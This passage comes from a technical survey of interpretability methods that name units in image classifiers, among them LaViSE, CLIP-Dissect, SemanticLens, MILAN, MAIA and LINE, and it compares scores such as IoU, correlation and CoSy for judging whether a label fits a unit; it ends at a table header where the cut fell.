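They applied this to the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photos of 365 kinds of place. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts, which is equivalent to Network Dissection, and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Allowing longer formulas could not lower the mean IoU, because the search can keep the shorter formula when nothing longer scores better. The higher average therefore does not by itself show that the formulas describe the filters properly.

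The individual cases are better evidence. Network Dissection labelled filter 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-part formula added pitches, baseball fields and courts for volleyball, tennis and badminton, excluded football fields, and scored 0.17. The filter evidently responds to sports grounds, and a bullring was only the closest single match. Fifteen of the 512 filters had "pool table" as their best single concept. Their longer formulas included "pool table OR arcade machine OR slot machine" and "pool table OR golf course OR fairway". The first seems to describe a games room and the second a flat green surface, a difference the single label hides.

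Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen filters. They judged that 69% combined concepts meaningfully and that 31% included some unrelated concepts, which makes those filters polysemantic. This judgement can depend on the reader's imagination. For example, the objects in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, but Broden has no word for these, so the list can look random. A formula can therefore point to a missing concept, but a person has to recognise it.

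The formulas also helped predict the network's behaviour. A filter for water that is not blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". Colouring the water in a picture blue changed the prediction to "grotto", both in this network and in several others.

The formulas cover only the strongest 0.5% of a filter's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) groups a filter's activations into ranges and finds a formula for each. Beam search may also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and introduces a faster algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula. Using it, La Rosa and Gilpin found that 10–40% of beam-search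 explanations were suboptimal where concepts overlapped.

Even the best formula depends on where the masks come from. When La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the human annotations of ADE20K with a segmentation model's, the average IoU for the highest range of activations changed little, from 0.070 to 0.079. But the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their concepts in that range. One filter's explanation changed from "CD player" to "video player", which is harmless. In other cases, neither set had a word for the pattern that the images shared. The exact wording of a formula is therefore less trustworthy than the general kind of thing it describes.

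### LaViSE: from activations to words

Yang and colleagues wanted filter names that were not limited to the annotated list. Their method, LaViSE, still needs annotated images, but it uses them to train a translator, called the explainer, instead of picking names from the annotations. The target model's weights stay fixed.

Each step of training the explainer on a ResNet-50 starts with an annotated image and its 2,048 activation maps from the last block, each 7 by 7 cells. If the annotation outlines a horse, the software shrinks the outlined area to the same grid and multiplies every map by it, which sets all values outside the horse to zero. The explainer turns these masked maps into a list of 300 numbers. Training aims to bring this list close to the one that represents the word "horse".

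That second list is a word embedding. Yang and colleagues used GloVe, a public set of embeddings for 400,000 words, computed from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The list for "horse" is much closer to the list for "pony" than to the list for "stapler".

Let v̂ be the explainer's output, v_t the embedding of the right concept and v_c that of a wrong one, all scaled to length 1. The loss is

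Σ max(0, 1 − v_t · v̂ + v_c · v̂), summed over all the wrong concepts c.

This is a hinge rank loss. Each product is the cosine similarity between the output and a word. If the output has a similarity of 0.8 to "horse", the correct word, and 0.3 to "fence", the term for "fence" is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. Training reduces this term by moving the output towards "horse" and away from "fence". If the similarity to "fence" were −0.3, the sum would be −0.1, which the loss would replace with zero. Most wrong words continue to influence training, because a word's term reaches zero only when the correct word's similarity is at least 1.0 higher, a large gap for cosine similarities.

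LaViSE can return words that no annotator used, because the explainer outputs a point among the embeddings. For example, the annotations may include "football" but not "stadium". If a filter responds to stands full of spectators, the explainer may output a point closer to "stadium" than to any word it was trained on. Yang and colleagues tested this by training on 70% of the 1,208 object categories they kept from Visual Genome and holding back the rest. LaViSE found some of the held-back categories, and found more of them when it was trained on a larger share of the categories.

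This way of finding new words has a weakness, because the embeddings come from text. "Referee" is probably close to "football" because articles mention them together, not because they look alike. LaViSE could plausibly return "referee" for a filter whose images show only grass and goalposts. An unannotated word therefore needs checking against the images more than an annotated one.

### Filter attention and the choice of words

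The explainer learned from masked versions of all 2,048 maps, and it does badly with one filter's map alone. To name a single filter, Yang and colleagues therefore keep all the maps and weight each one by how closely its spatial pattern matches the target filter's. If F_u is the target's map and F_k any other, the explainer receives

F_k′ = cos(F_u, F_k) · F_k, for every filter k.

They call this "filter attention". Suppose each map has four cells, two for the top of the image and two for the bottom, and the target filter's map is (0, 0, 1, 1).

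| Other filter's map | Cosine with the target | Map after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3, 3) | 1 | (0, 0, 3, 3) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71) |

A filter active in the same place as the target is unchanged, and one active elsewhere disappears. A filter that responds everywhere keeps most of its strength, including in the top half, where the target was inactive.

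The explainer turns the weighted maps into a point, and the software collects the words nearest to it. It repeats this for each of the filter's top-activating images, pools the words and ranks them by how often they occur. If three images gave "lawn, grass, field", "grass, meadow, lawn" and "grass, golf, turf", the label would begin "grass, lawn". Counting across images removes words that come from a single odd picture, but not words for a background that the images share.

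The word lists also allow comparisons between models. Yang and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 annotated object categories. One started from ImageNet weights and the other from random weights. Their accuracy was comparable, but LaViSE found 219 concepts in the pretrained model and 150 in the other.

### Which labels people preferred

To compare the two methods, Yang and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers 15 images per filter with the active regions highlighted, and at least three workers judged each filter. Precision in the table is the share of filters for which the workers accepted the method's first word. The last two columns give the share of side-by-side ratings that favoured each method.

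| Target network and its training data | Probe dataset | Precision, Network Dissection | Precision, LaViSE | Preferred Network Dissection | Preferred LaViSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Places365 | Broden | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, COCO | COCO | 0.42 | 0.70 | 12% | 49% |
| ResNet-50, COCO | COCO | 0.38 | 0.68 | 12% | 48% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (layer4) | Visual Genome | 0.24 | 0.46 | 18% | 42% |
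| ResNet-50, ImageNet (layer3) | Visual Genome | 0.20 | 0.26 | 12% | 28% |

LaViSE did better than Network Dissection in every comparison, but by very different margins. With Broden, the dataset built for Network Dissection, the gap in precision was four points. With COCO it was 28 points or more, probably in large part because Network Dissection had only 80 words to choose from. Vocabulary explains less of the gap in the Visual Genome rows, where LaViSE also had to choose from the annotated categories. The annotations may have mattered more there, because Visual Genome marks objects with rectangles that include a good deal of background, and Network Dissection's score depends directly on the shape of the mask.

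In every row a good part of the ratings favoured neither method, and in the last row it was 60%.

Oikarinen and colleagues have a more basic objection to studies like this and to the original test of Network Dissection. Like the clarity score, these tests use only the images that activate a filter most. Raters can judge whether "dog" fits those images, but not whether the filter responds to other dogs. On Oikarinen and colleagues' own measure, which uses all the images, Network Dissection has a correlation of 0.12 for the ResNet-50, against 0.24 for the best single-concept method. That comparison did not include LaViSE, so the evidence for its lead over Network Dissection comes from the narrower test.

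### Does the word belong to the filter?

Yang and colleagues compared filter attention with three simpler ways of preparing the explainer's input. The first passes on all the maps unchanged. The second blanks out everything in the picture except the target filter's active region and runs the network again. The third runs the network on the full picture and applies the mask to the activation maps. These are the shares of first words that raters accepted:

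| Target network and its training data | Maps unchanged | Mask on the picture | Mask on the maps | Filter attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, COCO | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (layer4) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (layer3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

In the ImageNet networks, the explainer clearly needs information about where the target filter was active. Masking the image is not an adequate substitute, perhaps because the network was not trained on masked images. Filter attention outperforms masking the maps by about ten points in the last layer. In layer3 its advantage is very small, and its automatic score is slightly lower (0.207 against 0.210 for the top 20 words).

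On COCO, raters accepted 66% of the words when the maps were unchanged, compared with 70% for the full method. With unchanged maps, the explainer receives no information about the target filter, which only determines which images are in its top-activating set. On COCO, then, LaViSE comes close to captioning the images that activate a filter most.

Filter attention adds information about where a filter responds, but hardly any about what it detects there. Suppose two filters are active on golf balls, one responding to the dimples and the other to the round outline. Their maps have the same shape, so the other 2,046 filters get nearly the same weights in both cases, and the explainer produces nearly the same word. LaViSE, like a heatmap, therefore does not separate the dimples from the outline. Only a difference in the filters' top images could separate them, for instance if the outline filter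 also responded to oranges.

Neither of Yang and colleagues' evaluations could detect this problem. Raters accept a word if it fits what they see in the highlighted regions, and the automatic score counts any annotated object that overlaps the region enough. A word for the golf ball passes both, whichever feature of the ball the filter responds to. The control with a randomly initialised network shows that the explainer does not produce good words from meaningless activations, but it tests the layer as a whole rather than the link between one filter and one word.

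The argument for the design is that many filters capture a concept jointly. If so, a single filter may have no meaning of its own, and the most accurate way to describe it is to describe the group it is active with. That seems reasonable for describing what a layer represents or what a set of photographs contains, but it is riskier when an auditor wants to intervene on the model. An auditor who switches off a filter labelled "horse" and finds the horse score unchanged might conclude that the model does not use the concept, even though the neighbouring filters that supplied the label are still active.

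One direct test would be to set the target filter's own map to zero before running the explainer, while keeping the weights that filter determined for the other maps. If the word stays the same, it came from the other filters. That would probably happen often, since 2,047 maps would remain in the input. Network Dissection does not have this fault because its IoU uses only the target filter's map. The two methods can complement each other: LaViSE can suggest a word from outside the annotations, and the auditor can then collect pictures of that concept and measure whether the filter itself responds to them.

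## Naming units with vision-language and generative models

CLIP made it largely unnecessary to outline concepts by hand. It has two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. Its developers trained it on batches of N captioned pictures, raising the cosine similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowering it between that picture and the other N − 1 captions. Anyone can now compute how well an unlabelled photograph matches the word "grass". Newer models can also write captions or generate images from text, so an auditor can test a unit's proposed name on pictures generated for that test.

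### Matching activations to words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels filters using CLIP's image-text similarities instead of annotations. The method needs the target model's activations, a set of unlabelled probe images and a list of candidate words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. For every image i and word j, it computes the similarity P(i, j) = I_i · T_j, the dot product of CLIP's image and text vectors. It also records the mean of the filter's activation map for each image. It then labels the filter with the word whose similarities across the images best fit these means.

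Suppose there are four probe images and two candidate words. A softmax has turned CLIP's similarity scores into the probability that each word describes each image.

| Probe image | Filter's activation | "grass" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf course | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Billiard table | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Hay meadow | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Snowy street | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The filter is active on the first two pictures. Multiplying the probabilities for those two gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "grass" and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "green", so "green" fits better. The hay meadow, which is not part of the calculation, also favors "green" over "grass", because it contains grass but barely activates the filter.

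The full score also corrects for words that suit almost any filter:

score(t, k) = log p(t | B_k) − λ · log p(t).

B_k is the set of images that activate filter k most, p(t | B_k) is the product just computed for word t, and p(t) is the average of that product over all the filters in the layer. With λ = 1, the score is the logarithm of the ratio p(t | B_k) / p(t). If the layer's averages are 0.09 for "green" and 0.03 for "grass", the ratios are 4 and 2, so "green" scores higher. In a layer with many filters for green things, the average for "green" might be 0.3. Its ratio would then drop to 1.2, and "grass" would score higher even though this filter had not changed.

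SoftWPMI, the version Oikarinen and Weng prefer, gives each image a degree of membership m in B_k. This falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero after that. Each image contributes the factor 1 + m(p − 1), where p is the word's probability for that image. Even if p is zero for the hundredth image, the factor is 0.03, so one odd picture cannot rule a word out completely. Comparing the whole columns by cosine similarity works much worse, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the filter. In one test on output units, whose correct names are known, cosine similarity found 16% of the names and SoftWPMI found 95%.

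The probe images do not have to show the concept. According to Oikarinen and Weng, CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, contains no dogs or birds. Using only these images, CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 output units that detect dog breeds and the right species for 22 of 59 that detect birds. It named the unit for the little blue heron from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. This is impressive but awkward for an audit, because an auditor cannot confirm the label "heron" by looking at pictures of other things.

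Oikarinen and Weng say that ignoring where in the image the filter responded makes simple patterns harder to detect, and that the method sometimes returns a more abstract word than the filter warrants.

### Placing units in CLIP's space

SemanticLens, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, gives each unit a position of its own among CLIP's images and texts, which makes a model searchable. The software takes a unit's top-activating images and traces which pixels contributed to the activation. It crops each image to leave out the parts whose contribution is below 1% of the maximum. This tracing needs the model's weights. It was not available for vision transformers, so there the researchers enlarged a coarse spatial map to the size of the image instead. A CLIP-style model F then turns each crop x_i into a vector, and the unit's position is the average:

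ϑ_k = (1/n) · Σ F(x_i), summed over n crops.

Backgrounds that differ from crop to crop tend to cancel out in the average. In tests on ImageNet, 30 crops were enough for the average to stabilize.

To search the model, a user types a phrase t and the software ranks the units by

match(t, k) = cos(ϑ_t, ϑ_k) − cos(ϑ_0, ϑ_k),

where ϑ_0 is the vector for an empty prompt. The subtraction is necessary because some units lie fairly close to any text. For example, one unit might have a similarity of 0.24 to "watermark" and 0.22 to the empty prompt, and another 0.21 and 0.12. The first has the higher raw similarity, but the second is the better match, by 0.09 to 0.02. When Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 for "person", the closest filters were one for hijabs and one for dark skin. A picture can also serve as the query.

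Labelling applies the same formula to one unit and each word in a list. The subtracted term is the same for every word, so it affects only whether the unit gets a label, not which word scores highest. A unit that matches no word better than the empty prompt stays unlabelled.

Among the unlabelled units relevant to "ox", Dreyer and colleagues found filters for an Indian person, palm trees and watermarks. They give the filter for an Indian person the same number, 179, as the "long fur" filter, so either the number is a mistake or one filter received two quite different descriptions.

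A word without a matching unit is harder to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues found no filter for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford and concluded that the network had not learned them. But the naming model, Mobile-CLIP, may be poor at telling cattle breeds apart, in which case a filter for Herefords would go unnoticed.

Averaging also works badly for polysemantic units. If half of a unit's crops are lawns at (1, 0) and half are zebras at (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a similarity of only 0.71 to either. A phrase that describes neither, such as "striped lawn", might match best. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, avoid this by clustering the crops from a filter's top 20 images and using CLIP to find two phrases for each cluster. They also screen out filters whose activation at the 99th percentile is not much higher than at the median, because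 such filters may have no clear function to name.

### Describing the top images in free text

A label chosen from a list of single words cannot express a relation between things. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) gives the example of a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. The paper introduces MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit instead.

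MILAN learned from people. The researchers took about 20,000 units from seven networks and showed Mechanical Turk workers each unit's 15 top images with the active regions highlighted. Three workers described what the regions of each unit had in common, which produced 60,000 descriptions. The researchers trained a captioning network on these to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for the set of regions E. A second network estimates p(d), the probability of that description for any unit. MILAN collects up to 50 likely phrases and picks the one with the highest

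score(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d).

Suppose the captioning network gives "animals" a probability of 0.20 and "grass near animals" 0.15. Based on these probabilities alone, the label would be "animals". But if "animals" has a probability of 0.1 for any unit and "grass near animals" only 0.001, the scores are −1.15 and −0.52, so the more specific phrase scores higher. CLIP-Dissect applies the same kind of correction at full strength, which does not suit whole phrases because it also penalises common words like "the" and makes the text clumsy.

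MILAN described brass instruments as noodle dishes, used vague phrases such as "similar color patterns", and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. Oikarinen and Weng found its descriptions often too generic, while *LINE* describes them as too specific to capture broad concepts. Both criticisms may be right, because a captioning network can be vague about objects that its training descriptions rarely mentioned and too specific when a unit's 15 images happen to be alike.

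Describe-and-Dissect does not need a collection of human descriptions. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) sets out its three steps:

1. The software adds crops of the probe images to the probe dataset, so that small details can also appear among a unit's top images.
2. One model captions the top images, and GPT condenses the captions into a few candidate concepts.
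3. An image generator draws each candidate, and the software keeps the concept whose pictures activate the unit best.

The choice in the third step depends on how the unit responds as well as on the captions, but this step cannot help if the captions never mentioned the right concept. *LINE* attributes such omissions to the crops, because a small piece of a picture can be unrecognisable and lead to captions as broad as "various perched creatures". That explanation comes from comparing whole methods, not from running Describe-and-Dissect with and without crops. Dreyer and colleagues, who crop differently, consider cropping helpful.

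### Experimenting on a unit

When two things always occur together in the probe dataset, a unit's top images cannot show which one it responds to. For example, if every sheep in the dataset stands on grass, the unit may be responding to the sheep or to the grass. An auditor could test this by editing the sheep out of a picture, leaving the grass, and checking whether the unit still activates.

MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model that can also process images to run such experiments. The version of its prompt in *AnyBottle* (2026) lists five tools, which let the model fetch the unit's top-activating images, generate pictures from text, edit pictures, measure the unit's activation on any picture, and display the results. The model writes short Python programs that call these tools, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and revises its hypothesis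 after each result. In *AnyBottle*, it must give a description and a short label after 25 rounds.

This freedom makes MAIA less dependable than a fixed procedure. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that MAIA's first run gave no description for about 10 units of a ResNet-50 and 20 of a vision transformer. The paper used GPT-4o instead of the original GPT-4 model because it was cheaper and better. Other vision-language models failed to write code that ran, or lost track of the images in long prompts. These models were from 2024 or earlier, so the problem may be smaller now. OpenMAIA (2025) uses only open-source models, and *AnyBottle* has a compact prompt for models that run locally.

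Some of MAIA's difficulties came from having to put all the code for an experiment into a single function. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor called SAIA, which can write several blocks of code and reuse variables from earlier experiments. SAIA also has tools for summarising what a set of images has in common and for describing the regions that activated the unit.

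LINE (2026) gives the language model much less to do. The model only proposes concepts, and ordinary software does the rest:

1. The software measures the unit's activation on 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The five classes with the highest scores and five random ones go on a scoreboard, with new scores from generated pictures.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
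3. SDXL, an image generator, makes five "realistic" photos of the concept with varying angles and lighting.
4. The target model processes the five pictures. The unit's mean activation becomes the concept's score and goes on the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model reads the three best concepts and proposes a summary, which the software scores in the same way. The label is the concept with the highest score on the whole board.

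*LINE* traces this for unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. These are the main entries:

| Stage | Concept | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| Round 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| Round 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| Round 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| Round 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| Round 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

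A method limited to the starting list would have returned "pool table". The language model first proposed flatness as the common element, but the low score for "flat surface" ruled this out. The model then combined the pool table with the weights into "weightlifting", which scored far higher than anything else. The remaining seven rounds brought no improvement. In three of the ten rounds, the model proposed a concept already on the starting list, probably because the prompt bans only the concepts from earlier rounds.

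"Weightlifting" is clearly a better label than "pool table", but it may be incomplete. It scored twice as high as "dumbbell" and "barbell", so the equipment alone does not explain the unit's response. A generated picture of weightlifting probably also contains a person and a gym. "Pool table" also scored higher than either piece of equipment. The network had learned to recognise places, so the unit may respond to indoor recreation rooms, or it may be polysemantic. Pictures of an empty gym and of a weightlifter on a beach would help to decide, but LINE is not designed to seek them out, because it searches for the highest score rather than the most informative comparison. *LINE* acknowledges that the loop focuses too much on the best-scoring concept and neglects others, and recommends that auditors report the full scoreboard.

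The starting list also matters more than one might expect, given that the loop proposes new labels. On average, the language model supplied the final label for only a quarter of the units, and the others kept an ImageNet class name. One unit seemed to respond to graduation attire, but its starting list contained nothing related, and LINE never found the concept. More rounds help somewhat. In a 20-round test, scores rose quickly until about the fifth or sixth round, kept rising until the fifteenth and then levelled off.

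Ji and colleagues use generated pictures to check names they already have. CLIP had produced both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" for one ResNet-18 filter. They measured how reliably pictures generated from each phrase activated the filter. The first phrase scored 0.98 and the second 0.26, which suggests the second is wrong.

All of these experiments depend on the images the generator produces. If it puts grass under every sheep, the word "sheep" will score well as a label for a unit that responds only to grass. MAIA can edit out the grass, but only if the language model proposes that edit.

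### Working from outputs alone

Every method described so far needs the model's activations. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probabilities a classifier returns, so it describes the model's classes rather than its internal units. For each class, it searches for a text prompt that generates an image the classifier assigns to that class with high probability.

An earlier method, DEXTER (2025), also searches for prompts, but it uses gradients to improve them, so the auditor needs the model's weights. *LINE* adds that gradient-based methods use a lot of memory and often have to rely on older image generators, because every part of the process must be differentiable.

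Without gradients, UNBOX has one number per picture, and it turns this number into advice in words. Let s_t be the class's probability for the picture in round t. The software computes

trend = s_t − (moving average of earlier scores)

distance = max(0, target − s_t).

Suppose the latest picture scored 0.42, the moving average is 0.30 and the target is 0.90. The trend is +0.12, which counts as "up", and the distance to the target is 0.48, which would call for a large change. Each category has a short instruction. One language model reads these instructions and suggests how to change the prompt, and another rewrites it in at most 20 words. The software also records the best prompts and the important words in them. If the score has not changed for three rounds, the software instructs the first model to try a different subject or setting. At the end, the auditor gets a ranked list of words for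 the class.

Carnemolla and colleagues report that these lists exposed spurious correlations in classifiers for Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear against water, and for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The lists can therefore reveal shortcuts that an auditor did not already suspect. But a word on a list shows only that the classifier gave a high probability to pictures generated from prompts containing that word. If "lake" appears for a water bird class, the classifier may be responding to the water, or the generator may have added ducks. UNBOX also needs the probabilities, so it does not work with a service that returns only a label.

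### Choosing a method

| Method | Vocabulary | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | The user's word list | Activations | Under 4 minutes for five layers of a ResNet-50 | Too abstract a word for a simple pattern |
| SemanticLens | The user's word list or query | Activations and weights | About 30 crops to embed per unit | A compromise label for a polysemantic unit |
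| MILAN | Free text | Activation maps | About 56 minutes for the same five layers | Vague phrases and misidentified objects |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Free text | Activations | Captions and generated pictures for every unit | Too broad |
| MAIA | Free text | Activations | Many calls to a large model per unit | No description at all |
| LINE | Free text, starting from ImageNet classes | Activations | 6 to 9 minutes per unit | Only one of several patterns |
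| UNBOX | Free text | Class probabilities | Repeated picture generation per class | Cannot say which unit is responsible |

LINE was far slower than CLIP-Dissect, even though it ran on much newer graphics cards than the one Oikarinen and Weng used. It took 411 seconds per unit on a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, so one machine would need nearly ten days for the 2,048 filters of the last block. Image generation accounts for 88% of LINE's running time. For a whole layer, it makes sense to start with CLIP-Dissect or SemanticLens and save the slower experiments for units that matter to a decision or that have no convincing name.

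No procedure makes up for a naming model that lacks knowledge of the subject. Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect may fail on classifiers for astronomical images, and *LINE* gives the same warning about medical and satellite images. In medicine, several of these weaknesses combine. A list of common English words lacks most of the terms a dermatologist would use, and even if someone adds the right term, CLIP may not connect it with the right pictures. An image generator may draw a skin lesion that looks convincing to a layperson but has the wrong features. LINE also starts from ImageNet's animals and household objects, which have little to do with skin lesions.

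CLIP-Dissect always picks the best word on its list, even if none fits, so its labels can be misleading. SemanticLens can leave a unit unlabelled, which is safer, although a wrong word may still score higher than the empty prompt. A specialised naming model helps. Dreyer and colleagues, who examined a skin-cancer classifier, list WhyLesionCLIP among the models they used. If a field has no such model, a specialist should look through the units' top-activating images.

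## Testing whether a name is right

Labelling a unit "dog" means predicting that it responds to images containing dogs and not to other images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) judges labels by this standard. Testing the prediction requires two lists for the same images, one recording the unit's activation on each image and the other recording whether the image contains the concept named by the label. The paper shows that the tests in 19 earlier studies all compare two such lists. The studies differ mainly in the formula used for the comparison and in the source of the second list, which may be annotations, paid raters, a vision-language model or the prompts given to an image generator.

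The second list takes more resources to produce, so many researchers fill it in only for the top-activating images, which causes most of the problems.

### One unit and three labels

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 of the 50,000 images in a probe dataset. These include 950 of the dataset's 1,250 dog images, among them all 200 images of dalmatians. The other 50 show foxes and wolves. "Dog" is a better label than "dalmatian", although it isn't perfect. But if dalmatians produce the highest activations, the top twenty images may all be dalmatians, and someone who looks only at those will probably write "dalmatian".

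Three scores measure the fit between a label and a unit:

precision = active images with the concept / all images with the concept

recall = active images with the concept / all active images

IoU = active images with the concept / images that are active, have the concept, or both.

This is Network Dissection's IoU, computed over images instead of pixels. The table adds a third label, "animal", which is true of 20,000 images, including all 1,000 active ones. The last column is the Pearson correlation between the two lists, counting "active" and "present" as 1 and everything else as 0.

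| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dalmatian | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| dog | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| animal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Checking only whether images of the concept activate the unit measures precision, and ranks "dalmatian" above "dog". Checking only whether the active images show the concept measures recall, and ranks "animal" first. IoU and correlation both rank "dog" first. If raters see only the twenty dalmatians, all three labels get a perfect score, because a dalmatian is also a dog and an animal. The Mechanical Turk studies in Network Dissection and LaViSE tested labels this way.

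Some papers swap the words "precision" and "recall" because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept rather than the label as a predictor of the unit, so it is worth checking the formula before comparing numbers.

Most wrong labels are either too narrow or too broad. For example, "dog" is too narrow for a polysemantic unit that responds to both dogs and wheels, and "bird" is too broad for a unit that responds only to flying birds.

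### Which scores notice a bad label

Oikarinen and colleagues use these two kinds of error to test the scores. They start with a label that fits a unit well, then alter the concept's entries in the second list, which should lower any usable score. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the entries, making the concept artificially narrow. The extra labels test adds random entries until there are twice as many, making the concept artificially broad.

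In the "dog" example, deleting half the entries leaves 625, of which about 475 are active. Precision stays at 0.76 despite the missing entries, while IoU falls from 0.73 to 0.41. Doubling the entries to 2,500 instead leaves recall at 0.95 but lowers IoU to 0.37.

They ran both tests on 18 scores, using real units from vision and language models and simulated ones. A score passed if it dropped noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every version. The five that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ranks labels in the same order as IoU, since F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU). AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies.

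The first two columns below give the share of real units for which the score dropped. The last column shows how reliably each score ranked correct pairs of unit and concept above incorrect ones, tested on units whose correct concept is known, mostly output units. Perfect ranking would give 1, and guessing would give about 0.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
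| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| IoU, F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as CoSy uses it | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |

Most failures come from rare concepts. If a unit matches its concept perfectly and fires on one image in 1,000, deleting half of the concept's positive labels lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5. AUC, the chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it, falls only from 1 to 0.99975, because the mislabeled images are a tiny fraction of those labeled as lacking the concept. This matters in audits, where the concept of interest often appears in few images, as a watermark might.

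Passing both tests is necessary but doesn't prove that a score is good. Cosine similarity, for instance, passes, but adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations changes it a great deal. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the mean first. It also does best on units with known concepts, although these are output units, which may behave differently from hidden ones. Correlation seems the best default, provided the images are a fair sample. When half of them came from the unit's top activations and half were random, it failed the extra labels test too.

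### Scoring labels with generated images

Free-text labels raise a practical problem, because no annotated dataset has a class for "curly dense coat". Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, solved it by generating the images. The benchmark works as follows:

1. An image generator, SDXL by default, draws a set of pictures from the label. Kopf and colleagues used 50 per label in their own checks.
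2. The target model processes these pictures and a control set, usually the validation images of the dataset on which the model was trained. For each image, the software records the mean of the unit's activation map.
3. Two formulas compare the activations on the generated pictures, A₁, with those on the control images, A₀.

AUC = the share of all pairs of one control and one generated image in which the generated image has the higher activation

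MAD = (mean of A₁ − mean of A₀) / standard deviation of A₀.

A random label would get an AUC of 0.5. The mean activation difference (MAD) has no upper limit, and a value of 2 means that the mean activation for the generated pictures is two standard deviations above the control average.

Suppose the unit that responds to dogs is either on or off, generated dogs activate it as often as real ones do, and ties count as half. "Dalmatian" then gets an AUC of 0.99 and a MAD of 7.0, while "dog" gets 0.87 and 5.3. Both scores are higher for "dalmatian", even though it is the worse label. The control set includes the 1,000 active images whichever label the auditor tests, so neither score penalises "dalmatian" for leaving out 800 of them.

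Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this weakness is inherent in the approach. A list of concept images made from prompts always has missing labels, because the control set contains real dogs that nobody has marked as dogs. The benchmark therefore has to use a score that tolerates missing labels, and such a score also tolerates names that are too narrow. The researchers suggest measuring precision with generated pictures and recall with human raters, then combining the two into F1. In the example, F1 is 0.84 for "dog" and 0.33 for "dalmatian". The method works only if the raters see images from the unit's whole active range. If they saw only the twenty top images, "dalmatian" would have a recall and an F1 of 1, and the wrong name would again score best.

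Kopf and colleagues checked that the benchmark catches plainly wrong labels. They took 50 output units from each of four ImageNet models and scored both the true class names and randomly chosen ones. The true names averaged 0.98 to 0.99 on AUC and the random names 0.44 to 0.49. This is reassuring about gross errors, such as labelling a "submarine" unit "coffee mug", but the check did not include near misses. A low score is also hard to interpret when the label is vague. MILAN averaged 0.44 on a ResNet-50, but its labels included "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are poor labels and also nearly impossible to draw.

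### Comparing the naming methods

*LINE* (2026) compared four naming methods on CoSy, using 100 units per model. One of them, INVERT, picks the dataset class, or logical combination of classes, that a unit separates best from everything else. *LINE* also added a measure that correlates a unit's activations on real images with SigLIP's estimates of how well each image matches the label. SigLIP is a vision-language model similar to CLIP.

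| Target model and its training data | Score | LINE | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
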